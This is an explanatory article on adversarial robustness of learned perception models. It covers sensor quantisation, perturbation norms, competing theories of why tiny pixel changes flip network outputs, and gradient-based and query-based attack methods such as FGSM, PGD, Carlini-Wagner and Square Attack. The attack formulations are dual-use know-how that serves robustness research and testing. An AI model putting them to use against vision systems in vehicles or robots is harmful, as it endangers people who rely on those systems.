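# How small changes in digitised sensor data alter the output of learned perception models

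## How sensors turn the world into whole numbers, and what counts as a small change

A perception model is a program that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. It may label a photograph "dog", or use data from a car's cameras and laser scanner to draw a box around every vehicle and estimate the distance to each. Almost all such models are now neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose weights are learned from labelled examples. Their input is a list of whole numbers, because digital sensors round what they measure. In 2013 researchers found that very small changes to those numbers, often invisible to a person viewing the image, can change the output of an otherwise accurate network. The research field that grew out of this finding is usually called adversarial robustness. It is relevant to any machine that uses a network's output to steer or brake.

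How small a change is depends on what the sensor can record in the first place.

### One pixel, from light to the network

The European Machine Vision Association publishes a standard for measuring cameras, in which EMVA (2021) breaks the work of a pixel into a short chain. During the exposure, photons land on the pixel, and a fraction of them (the quantum efficiency) free electrons. A capacitor turns the collected charge into a voltage, an amplifier raises it, and an analogue-to-digital converter replaces the voltage with a whole number, the grey value. Everything before the rounding is proportional in an ideal sensor, so the mean grey value is

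$$\mu_y = K(\mu_e + \mu_d)$$

where $\mu_e$ is the number of electrons that light has freed, $\mu_d$ the number present even in the dark, and $K$ the gain, in grey values per electron.

Quantisation maps a continuous measurement to one of a finite set of values, and the converter does this by rounding. The gap between two neighbouring values is called the step, and the bit depth sets how many values there are. A converter with $k$ bits outputs whole numbers from 0 to $2^k-1$, so 0 to 255 at 8 bits and 0 to 4095 at 12 bits. Any brightness above this range is recorded as the top value.

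Rounding to the nearest value costs at most half a step. If the true voltage is equally likely to lie anywhere between two values, the error $e$ spreads evenly from −1/2 to +1/2 of a step, and its variance is

$$\int_{-1/2}^{1/2} e^2\,de = \frac{1}{12}$$

of a squared step, which makes a standard deviation of about 0.29 steps. EMVA adds this to the other noise in the pixel:

$$\sigma_y^2 = K^2(\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2) + \frac{1}{12}$$

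Here $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the noise from the read-out electronics, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the shot noise, the unavoidable random variation in how many electrons the light frees. This second variance equals the mean electron count.

In an invented but realistic example, a 12-bit pixel with a gain of 0.1 steps per electron collects 10,000 electrons, giving a grey value of about 1,000. Shot noise is √10,000 = 100 electrons, or 10 steps, far more than the 0.29 steps of noise from rounding. Two frames of the same motionless wall will therefore often differ by ten steps or more at that pixel, so a one-step change in raw data is ordinary.

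*Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) puts a typical phone sensor at 10 bits per pixel and single-lens reflex cameras at 12 to 14. Car sensors use more bits because they have to capture headlights and shadow in one frame. OmniVision's *OX08D10* (2025), a 3840 × 2160-pixel sensor for exterior car cameras, outputs 20 or 24 bits per pixel uncompressed, or 12 to 20 bits compressed.

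Networks seldom receive these raw values. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) describes the traditional arrangement, in which an image signal processor reworks the raw image before any vision software receives it. According to Delbracio and colleagues, the processor first subtracts the small positive value that a sensor gives in total darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours, and brightens the edges of the image, which the lens leaves dim. Each pixel sits under a red, green or blue filter, so the processor next estimates the two missing colours from the surrounding pixels. Two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are therefore estimates. The processor then applies white balance (dividing each colour channel by the estimated colour of the illumination), colour adjustment, noise reduction, and a tone curve that compresses the sensor's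 10 to 14 bits into 8 to 10.

Because of the tone curve, the amount of light an 8-bit step represents varies with brightness. Under the standard sRGB curve alone, the step from 254 to 255 spans about 36 steps of a 12-bit raw value, while a step near black spans little more than one.

Many systems then compress the picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) places quantisation and JPEG or similar encoding at the end of the conventional pipeline. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually coarsely. Raising one pixel's value by one before compression may have no effect on the decompressed image, or it may make one of those strengths round to a different value, which changes much of the block.

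Before an image reaches the network, software commonly divides each 8-bit value by 255 to give a number between 0 and 1. A change of one pixel level becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039. The camera can still deliver only 256 different values, but the network accepts any number in between, so a change computed on this finer scale may be lost when the values are rounded back to whole numbers.

### One lidar return

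A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the range, so a millimetre of range corresponds to less than 7 picoseconds. Ouster's *OS1 Mid-Range High-Resolution Imaging Lidar*, the June 2023 data sheet of a sensor for vehicles and robots, together with the packet format in Ouster's *Lidar Data*, yields these steps:

| Quantity | How the sensor stores it | Step |
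|---|---|---|
| Range | 19 bits | 1 mm |
| Range, low-data format | 15 bits | 8 mm |
| Horizontal angle | column number, 512, 1024 or 2048 per turn | 0.70°, 0.35° or 0.18° |
| Vertical angle | channel number, up to 128 across 45° | about 0.35° |
| Reflectivity | 8 bits | 1 of 256 levels |

The angular steps are by far the coarsest. At 50 metres, neighbouring columns are 15 cm apart even at the finest setting, while the range of each point is recorded in millimetres. These range steps are smaller than the measurement noise. For the previous hardware revision, which had a range step of 3 mm, Ouster reported that repeated measurements of a dark target had a standard deviation of 1 cm between 1 and 20 metres and 5 cm beyond 50 metres, or about 3 to 17 steps.

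Software uses each range and the two angles of its beam to calculate x, y and z coordinates, and Ouster's *Sensor Data* gives the conversion. The points from one sweep make up a point cloud. A change to a point cloud can add or remove points as well as move them, whereas a change to an image cannot add or remove pixels.

### What comes out

Perception models differ mostly in the form of their output. A classifier gives one class for the whole image, a detector gives boxes that each have a class and a confidence, a segmentation model gives a label for every pixel, and a depth model gives distances. All of them compute real numbers. A classifier might compute scores of 4.1 for "stop sign" and 4.0 for "speed limit" and return the class with the higher score, and a detector drops every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. A tiny change in the scores can therefore change the class or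 remove a box. Distances change gradually instead, so someone has to decide how many metres of change count as an error.

### Measuring a change

The perturbation is the difference between an altered input and the original one. Researchers measure its size mostly with three norms. L-infinity is the largest single change, L2 is the Euclidean length (square the changes, add them up, take the root), and L0 is the number of values changed. Take an image of four pixels with the values 52, 130, 131 and 200:

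| Change, in steps | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0, 0, +2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, −40 | 40 | 40 | 1 |

In a four-pixel image, changing every pixel by one step has the same Euclidean length as changing a single pixel by two steps. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, distinguishes dense attacks, which alter many values slightly, from sparse attacks, which alter a few values a lot.

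The norms differ much more on full-size images. A colour frame of 3840 × 2160 pixels holds almost 25 million values. Changing each value by one step gives an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of nearly 5,000.

A robustness test must therefore specify a norm and a perturbation budget, epsilon, which is the largest change it allows. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to eight steps. None of the three norms measures what a person would notice. For example, shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes nothing a viewer would care about, but the change can be very large under all three norms.

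### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The search is approximate, but it succeeded on every image they tried. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 steps of an 8-bit image. The network labelled all the altered pictures in the paper's illustration as ostriches, whatever they showed.

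Security researchers had reported a similar result a few months before Szegedy and colleagues, in a 2013 conference paper that went online in 2017. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered a handwritten 3 until a simple classifier labelled it a 7. They also got malicious PDF files past learned detectors by adding keywords, and five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear detector. They limited how much effort the attacker could put into the manipulation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that makes a network fail.

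Biggio and colleagues also classified attackers by what they know. An attacker with "perfect knowledge", now called white-box access, has the model's weights and gradients (the gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each input value). An attacker with black-box access has neither. The "limited knowledge" attacker of 2013 falls somewhere between, knowing the type of classifier and its input features but not having the trained model or its training data. Training a substitute on 100 samples labelled by the target made evasion almost as likely as perfect knowledge did. Szegedy and colleagues found that images computed against one network could also fool another, although on handwritten digits the resulting error rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps, but it is not a reliable defence.

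The words "on purpose" in the definition matter because a worst-case change can do far more damage than a random change of similar size. A random change alters each pixel by a chance amount. A worst-case change is the most damaging one the budget allows, or in practice the most damaging one a search can find. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on a small digit-reading network. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images. Adversarial changes averaging 0.065 caused an error on every image. In a separate illustration, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The researchers pictured adversarial examples as lying around an image in small pockets that random sampling almost never hits, so a model can pass many noise tests and still have adversarial examples.

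### Why react to something the sensor cannot record?

An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so the camera or file format cannot distinguish two inputs that differ by less than that at every pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, therefore expected a sensible classifier to give both inputs the same class whenever $\|\eta\|_\infty < \epsilon$, where $\eta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is the precision of the sensor.

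"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes an example in which changing each input value by 0.007 changed the output of GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier. This change equals one step of an 8-bit image. One step is about 0.0039 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, but GoogLeNet scales its input differently.

The premise needs some qualification. One step is the smallest change that an 8-bit file keeps, so the demonstration is a borderline case for the argument. A camera also records patterns fainter than one step if enough pixels share them. If the light rises everywhere by 0.3 of a step, roughly three pixels in ten move up to the next value, because the voltages are scattered between whole values. The average over ten thousand pixels then shows the rise clearly.

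The harder part of the puzzle remains, which is why the faint pattern in an adversarial image changes the output more than heavy noise does, even though people can see no connection between the pattern and whether the picture shows a dog. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by noting that a weighted sum over very many inputs can change a lot when each input changes a little.

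## Why many tiny changes can add up to a wrong answer

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which multiplies every input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and answers "dog" if the total is above zero. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the total by

$$w\cdot(x+\eta)-w\cdot x=w\cdot\eta$$

Suppose each value may move by at most $\epsilon$. The total rises most when every $\eta_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its weight, so $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ and

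$$w\cdot\eta=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon mn$$

where $m$ is the mean size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. Flipping all the signs lowers the total by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the L-infinity norm of this perturbation stays at $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are, while the change in the score grows with $n$.

### One step on every value of a photograph

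Many image classifiers take colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes $n$ = 150,528 values. Let every weight have size 0.01 and let every value move by one step, 1/255. Each value then shifts the score by only 0.00004, but the whole image shifts it by

$$\frac{1}{255}\times 0.01\times 150{,}528\approx 5.9$$

If the original photograph scored +3, which a standard logistic classifier converts to 95% confidence in "dog", the altered one scores −2.9, or about 5% confidence.

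Now choose the sign of each one-step change by tossing a coin. Most of the contributions cancel, and the standard deviation of what remains is $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, about 0.015. The aligned change is $\sqrt{n}\approx 388$ times larger. (If the weights differ in size the ratio is a little lower, about 310 for weights that follow a bell curve.)

Tests with random noise miss this problem. Noise that raises or lowers each pixel at random would have to change each one by 388 steps to move the score by 5.9 in a typical draw, and an 8-bit image has only 255 steps. Trying more random patterns hardly helps, because the chance that one reaches even a tenth of the aligned change is below 1 in $10^{326}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms. Training on such noise also protects little against attack. Goodfellow and colleagues added random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ to the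 training images of a digit-reading network, and its error rate under attack was still 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests the aligned perturbation on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Moving every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised the error to 99%. That is a large change, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people still read them easily.

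Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same sum to work on deep networks, with the gradient in place of the weights. One step along the signs of the gradient (the fast gradient sign method) fooled the networks they tried.

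### How straight is the path?

A ReLU network divides its input space into a huge number of regions and is exactly linear inside each one. Its slope changes only at the borders, where some unit switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, used this to test the linear account without sampling. They drew a straight line from an image to its attacked version. For each unit in a layer, they solved for the point on the line where the unit's input crosses zero and cut the line there, then repeated this on every piece for the next layer. The cuts include every point on the line where the network's slope changes.

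Sotoudeh and Thakur found many borders between linear regions on the line from an original image to its attacked version, whereas the linear account, taken literally, puts both images in the same region. In a normally trained network for handwritten digits, this line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. Neighbouring regions can have nearly equal gradients, so they compared the gradients too. Averaged over the images, the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%.

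So the networks are unusually crooked in exactly the direction where the linear account needs them to be straight. The adding-up survives, though, because for any such network

$$f(x+\eta)-f(x)=\int_0^1\nabla f(x+t\eta)\cdot\eta\;dt$$

The score changes by the average slope along the path multiplied by the perturbation $\eta$. The slope may vary a great deal, as long as enough of it stays aligned with $\eta$. In this experiment, enough of it stayed aligned that a single gradient step changed the network's answer for every attacked image.

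Networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same change in input. This contradicts the claim that networks fail because they are too linear. A linear function is robust to small input changes if its slope is small.

Weighted sums seem to contribute some of the steepness at the last layer. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) trained an image classifier in the normal way with two alternative final steps. The usual one computes a weighted sum for each class, and the other picks the class whose typical feature vector is nearest. Under a very small L-infinity budget, the usual version's accuracy collapsed while the other's stayed high, though Wang used only one attack for this comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Wang attributes the gap to the wide angle between a network's feature vector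 and even the correct class's weights (67° on average in one standard network). On this account, the angle makes the weighted sum small compared with those vectors, so a small aligned change is large relative to the sum. The distance-based version is worse at telling similar classes apart.

A large number of inputs, $n$, does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable to small changes. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) reports that Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples and showed that the problem need not worsen as the number of inputs grows. If each pixel of a picture is replaced with four copies, the total change in score that an attacker can cause quadruples, but so does the difference in score between a dog and a cat, so the attacker gains nothing. The classifier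 becomes vulnerable when its weights are large in directions where real dogs and cats differ only slightly.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

One possible reason a classifier relies on patterns too faint to see is that they improve its accuracy. Suppose every dog photograph contains the same faint texture, which shifts each of 10,000 pixels half a step up or down, and every cat photograph contains the reverse. The rest of the picture adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 10 steps at each pixel, so nobody can see the texture. A classifier that averages all 10,000 pixels, flipping the sign wherever the dog texture shifts down, gets +0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats, with a standard deviation of only $10/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.1$. It is wrong about three times in ten million. An attacker who moves each pixel of a dog photograph one step against the texture changes the average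 from +0.5 to −0.5, which reverses the answer. Random one-step noise moves the average by only about 0.01.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that real image collections are full of such patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]>0$. It is robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$, $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y f(x+\delta)]>0$. Ordinary training rewards usefulness but not robustness, so a network learns fragile features along with robust ones.

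The researchers tested the idea by relabelling images. For each training image, they picked a wrong class, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as a cat, and labelled the result "cat". To a person, the new collection looks like the old one with wrong labels. They then trained a new network on this collection and tested that network on the original, unaltered images with their correct labels.

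The fresh network reached good accuracy, but it would have learned nothing useful if adversarial perturbations were meaningless quirks of one network. In one version of the experiment, a fixed rule relabelled every dog as a "cat", so a network that relied on visible shapes would have made systematic errors at test time. Even in that version, the fresh network learned from the fragile patterns.

The result shows that some perturbations contain real information about the classes, but not that all do. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples Nakkiran constructed from which a network cannot learn anything general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate kind.

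### What geometry forces on any classifier

Another group of researchers looked for reasons that have nothing to do with what a network has learned. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat an image as a point in a cube with one axis per pixel value. In a space with very many dimensions, almost all the volume of a large region lies close to its border. If a classifier gives a class at most half of the cube, the points just outside that class therefore come close to nearly everything in it. A random image of the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

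$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

This holds for every classifier. $U$ is the peak density of the class, and equals 1 if the class's images are spread evenly over the cube.

For such an evenly spread class the bound is severe. One step on all 150,528 values has an L2 length of 1.52, and at that distance at most one image in 20 million would be safe. (The perturbation need not consist of single steps, however; it may put the same length into a few pixels.)

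Photographs are far from evenly spread. Suppose a class keeps every value within half of the brightness range, which still allows far more variety than real dogs show. $U$ is then at least $2^{150{,}528}$, and the bound guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about 129, equivalent to changing every value by 85 steps. The L-infinity version, which has the same form with $\epsilon$ as the change per value, is even weaker. At 1/255 it guarantees nothing even for $U=1$. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, not the number of dimensions, is the main cause of models' vulnerability to small changes. They mention that Fawzi and colleagues obtained related limits by assuming that a generator turns random numbers into images, so those limits depend on how well a generator describes real photographs.

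*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives a different bound, which does not depend on where photographs lie. It considers bell-curve noise added to a single image, with standard deviation $\sigma$ per value. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the copies must lie within an L2 distance of $2.33\,\sigma$ of an error. The noise itself moves the image about $388\,\sigma$, so a well-chosen change can be some 170 times shorter. For a given error rate, a flat border, such as a linear classifier has, keeps errors as far away as possible, which is a difficulty for explanations that blame linearity.

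All of these bounds concern changes that lead to a wrong class, without specifying which one. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) object that an attacker can usually choose which wrong class the model outputs, and closeness to some border does not explain this. They also note that the real images of a class could all lie far from the borders of its region.

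Shamir and colleagues base their explanation on the number of pixels changed, known as the L0 norm. Suppose a network has ten classes and all but ten of its inputs are held fixed. Within one linear region, a 10 × 10 matrix describes how the ten scores respond to those inputs. The matrix almost always has an inverse, so an attacker can solve for the pixel changes that move the scores in any desired direction. At the next border the matrix changes and the attacker solves again. Changing the same pixels repeatedly does not increase the L0 norm, so the attacker needs only ten pixels in total, plus one spare to avoid getting stuck at a border. On a small digit-reading network, Shamir and colleagues chose 11 of the 784 pixels and, by changing only those, gave a 7 the exact scores of any other digit, but the search failed with ten pixels.

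The argument allows the changed values to be any real numbers, including ones far outside the range from 0 to 255. It therefore explains why a few changes of unlimited size are enough, but it has little bearing on one-step changes to every pixel.

### Smoothness takes parameters

A model can fit its training data and still change abruptly between examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, worked out how large a model must be to avoid this. They measure abruptness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest change in the output per unit of L2 change in the input. For $N$ training examples with $n$ inputs each, and a model with $p$ adjustable parameters,

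$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{Nn}{p}}$$

up to constants and logarithms, whenever the model fits the labels more closely than their random errors should permit.

The proof starts with one fixed, smooth function. On high-dimensional data that satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, the function's output stays close to its average for almost every input, so it is unlikely to fit the random errors in the labels. The probability that it fits them by chance shrinks like $e^{-Nn/L^2}$, ignoring constants. A model with $p$ parameters can represent, in effect, about $e^p$ different functions. One of them can be expected to fit the errors only if $p$ is at least about $Nn/L^2$, and rearranging this gives the law.

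ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, has about 1.28 million training photographs. At 150,528 values per photograph, a Lipschitz constant near 1 would require about 190 billion parameters, and a network with 25 million parameters could not have a constant below about 88. These figures show only how the bound scales. In the version restated by *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), the bound includes a factor of 1/512 or less, which would reduce the 88 to a harmless value. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the condition on the data, and the 2026 paper extends the law to models with several outputs and to data in which each example depends on the one before. Every version gives only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, so training may still find a rough fit even when the network has enough parameters for a smooth one.

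### More features than dimensions

The newest account looks inside the network. Between two layers a network passes on a list of numbers, and it appears to represent properties such as fur or wheels as directions in the space of those lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for 512 directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means that a network packs in more features than that, at other angles. Reading off feature $j$ from the layer's state $h$ then gives

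$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

where $v_j$ is the feature's direction and $a_j$ its true strength. The sum is interference from the other features. An ordinary image activates few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, each with the sign that pushes the reading the same way. This is the linear argument again, applied to features instead of pixels.

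Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether vulnerability to attack is linked to superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They used a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. This kind of network stores more features per dimension when each feature appears less often, so they controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared. Across 30 networks trained at different settings, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from one dip where the network had arranged its features in opposite pairs. When they trained the same kind of network on attacked inputs, it became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension.

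In ResNet18, a real image classifier, researchers can't control superposition or count the features directly. Gorton and Lewis instead trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the classifier's internal states from a small number of features at a time. This worked better on versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attacks, which suggests that they have less superposition. In the last stage, a many-step attack also made 2.8 times as many features active as a clean image did, although a one-step attack made almost no difference. Both results fit the superposition account but don't prove it, because something else about robust networks might make their states easier to rebuild.

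Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) made more precise predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their toy network picks the class with the most evidence in its input, after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. A formula gives the best attack from the angles between the directions that represent the classes. Attacks found by ordinary search closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A perfect match would score 1, and random directions scored 0.

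They then added bottlenecks to vision transformers, a current type of image classifier, trained on small photographs. An attack that changes the classifier's answer from "truck" to "car" also raises the score for "ship" and lowers the one for "horse", and the account predicts these side effects from the weights of the last layer alone. With ten classes and a two-dimensional bottleneck, the predicted and actual side effects correlated at 0.89. With a ten-dimensional bottleneck, the correlation fell to 0.16. Networks without a bottleneck showed the same trend when strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, made them use fewer dimensions.

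Stevinson and colleagues computed both the 0.89 and the 0.16 from successful attacks, so attacks still worked even where the figure was 0.16 and interference between classes explained little of their form. They therefore say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but may not be necessary. Interference in earlier layers could explain some of what interference between classes does not, but testing this requires first finding the features in those layers. The two-dimensional version was also a poor classifier, with 59% clean accuracy against 89% for the ten-dimensional one.

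### Experiments that separate the accounts

Training data also affects how easily small changes mislead a model, so the number of inputs and the linearity of the parts cannot be the whole cause. Ilyas and colleagues showed this by building a new training set. For each original training image, they took a picture chosen without regard to the label and adjusted it until it produced the same internal features as the training image in a network trained to resist attacks. They then trained a new network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way. It was fairly robust on normal test images, although the image size and training method had not changed. When they built the pictures from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network had good accuracy on unaltered images but almost no robustness.

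The toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues support the same conclusion. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, they found no adversarial example in 1,000 attempts, even though the network was entirely linear. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

Fragile features cannot be the whole cause either. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that image networks with random weights have adversarial examples even though they have learned no patterns.

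The relabelling experiment rules out the view that all perturbations are noise, but Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could also explain the result, because an attack works by activating many features that are useful in their own right.

Transfer between networks is a better test of these explanations. The geometric account predicts an error near each image but doesn't explain why two networks would share it, as they often do. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to fool a deep digit-reading network, then gave the same images to a shallow linear one. When both networks were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The linear account attributes this to similar weights, while Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to similar fragile features. Under the superposition account, the networks must also have arranged their features at similar angles. Stevinson and colleagues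 tested this by changing which inputs tended to occur together in the training data. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently and 5% of attacks transferred, but when the inputs were strongly correlated, nearly all the networks arranged their features the same way and 98% transferred. The task was the same in both cases, so in this toy setting at least, learning the same features was not enough for most attacks to transfer.

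The accounts also differ on why a larger network would help. Bubeck and Sellke attribute the benefit to the total number of parameters, while the superposition account attributes it to the number of dimensions available per feature. Comparing networks with equal parameter counts but different layer widths would help to distinguish the two. One toy result gives some support to the superposition account. With the bottleneck fixed, robust accuracy fell as Stevinson and colleagues added classes, even though each new class also added parameters. However, Bubeck and Sellke's law does not strictly apply to that task, because its labels contain no random errors.

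## Finding the worst small change and measuring robustness with it

To measure how sensitive a given network is, researchers have to find a damaging change near a given image, and they do it with the same tool that trains the network. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label less probability. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

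$$\max_{\delta}\;L(f(x+\delta),y)\quad\text{such that}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ the image, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the perturbation. The first condition is the budget, and the second keeps every pixel value between black and full brightness. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A targeted attack instead raises the probability of a chosen wrong label $t$.

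*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing exact robustness is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and that exact methods do not scale to large ones. Attacks therefore begin at some starting point, increase an objective step by step, and return the best point they reach, which may not be the maximum.

### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

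$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

This is the worst-case change described earlier for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights. For a deep network it is only a guess based on the gradient at the original image, but it takes little computation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Changing each value by about a fifth of the pixel values' standard deviation gave their network an error rate of 87%, and the network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

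Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y))\big)$$

The sign sets the direction in which each value moves, and $\alpha$ sets how far. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one, which under L-infinity means clipping. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the method moves towards higher loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual version, which starts from a random point inside the budget. Testers often run it from several such points and keep the worst result.

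A model with two inputs shows why the extra steps help. Let both pixel values be 100, let the budget be four steps, and let the model answer "dog" whenever this score is above zero:

$$s=x_1+2\,|x_2-99|-100$$

The loss rises as the score falls, so the attack moves each value against the slope of $s$. At the original image the slopes are 1 and 2, both positive, so both values should go down.

| Move | $x_1$, $x_2$ | Score |
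|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 100 | 2 |
| Fast gradient sign, one step of 4 | 96, 96 | 2 |
| Projected gradient descent, first step of 3 | 97, 97 | 1 |
| Second step of 3, before projection | 94, 100 | −4 |
| Second step, after projection | 96, 100 | −2 |

The single large step takes $x_2$ far enough past the low point at 99 that the score ends where it began. The smaller step stops at 97, where the slope in $x_2$ has reversed, so the second step raises $x_2$ while $x_1$ keeps falling. The second step takes $x_1$ to 94, which is outside the budget, and the projection returns it to 96. The score is now negative and the answer has changed.

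The worst allowed point is (96, 99), with a score of −4. An attack with steps of 3 never reaches it, because $x_2$ keeps jumping between 97 and 100. If the model's score were three points higher everywhere, the attack would fail even though an adversarial example existed.

### The smallest change that works

Instead of fixing the budget, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the shortest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. Their L2 attack minimises

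$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$ before it converts the scores to probabilities. With $\kappa=0$, the term $g$ is positive while another class leads and falls to zero once $t$ has caught up. From then on the search only has to shorten the perturbation. A larger $\kappa$ forces $t$ to lead by that margin, which gives a longer perturbation and a more confident mistake. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attack finds a good value by repeated bisection. To keep pixels in range, Carlini and Wagner wrote each altered value as $\frac12(\tanh w+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$, and searched over $w$.

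Of the seven candidates compared for $g$, cross-entropy was the worst, giving perturbations about three times as long as the best. Earlier work had mostly used it. Its gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ near an unaltered image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so a $c$ large enough to start the search was far too large later.

They also found that the score of the target class changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. This fits the earlier point that the effects of many small changes add up even though the gradient varies along the way.

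Carlini and Wagner report that, in an extreme case, changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value made Inception v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, produce a wrong label. Such a change moves each value by at most one step. Like the other attacks here, theirs searches over fractions of a step, and they rounded the result to whole steps before counting a success.

### Searching without gradients

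An attacker without a model's weights can still send it images and, if it returns scores, estimate the gradient by nudging one input value at a time and recording how the scores change. This would take 150,528 queries per step for a 224 × 224 colour image, so practical attacks either nudge many values together in random directions or avoid using a gradient. The Square Attack, which uses no gradient, often succeeds within a few thousand queries. It changes randomly placed squares of the image by as much as the budget allows, and keeps a change only if it makes the correct label less likely.

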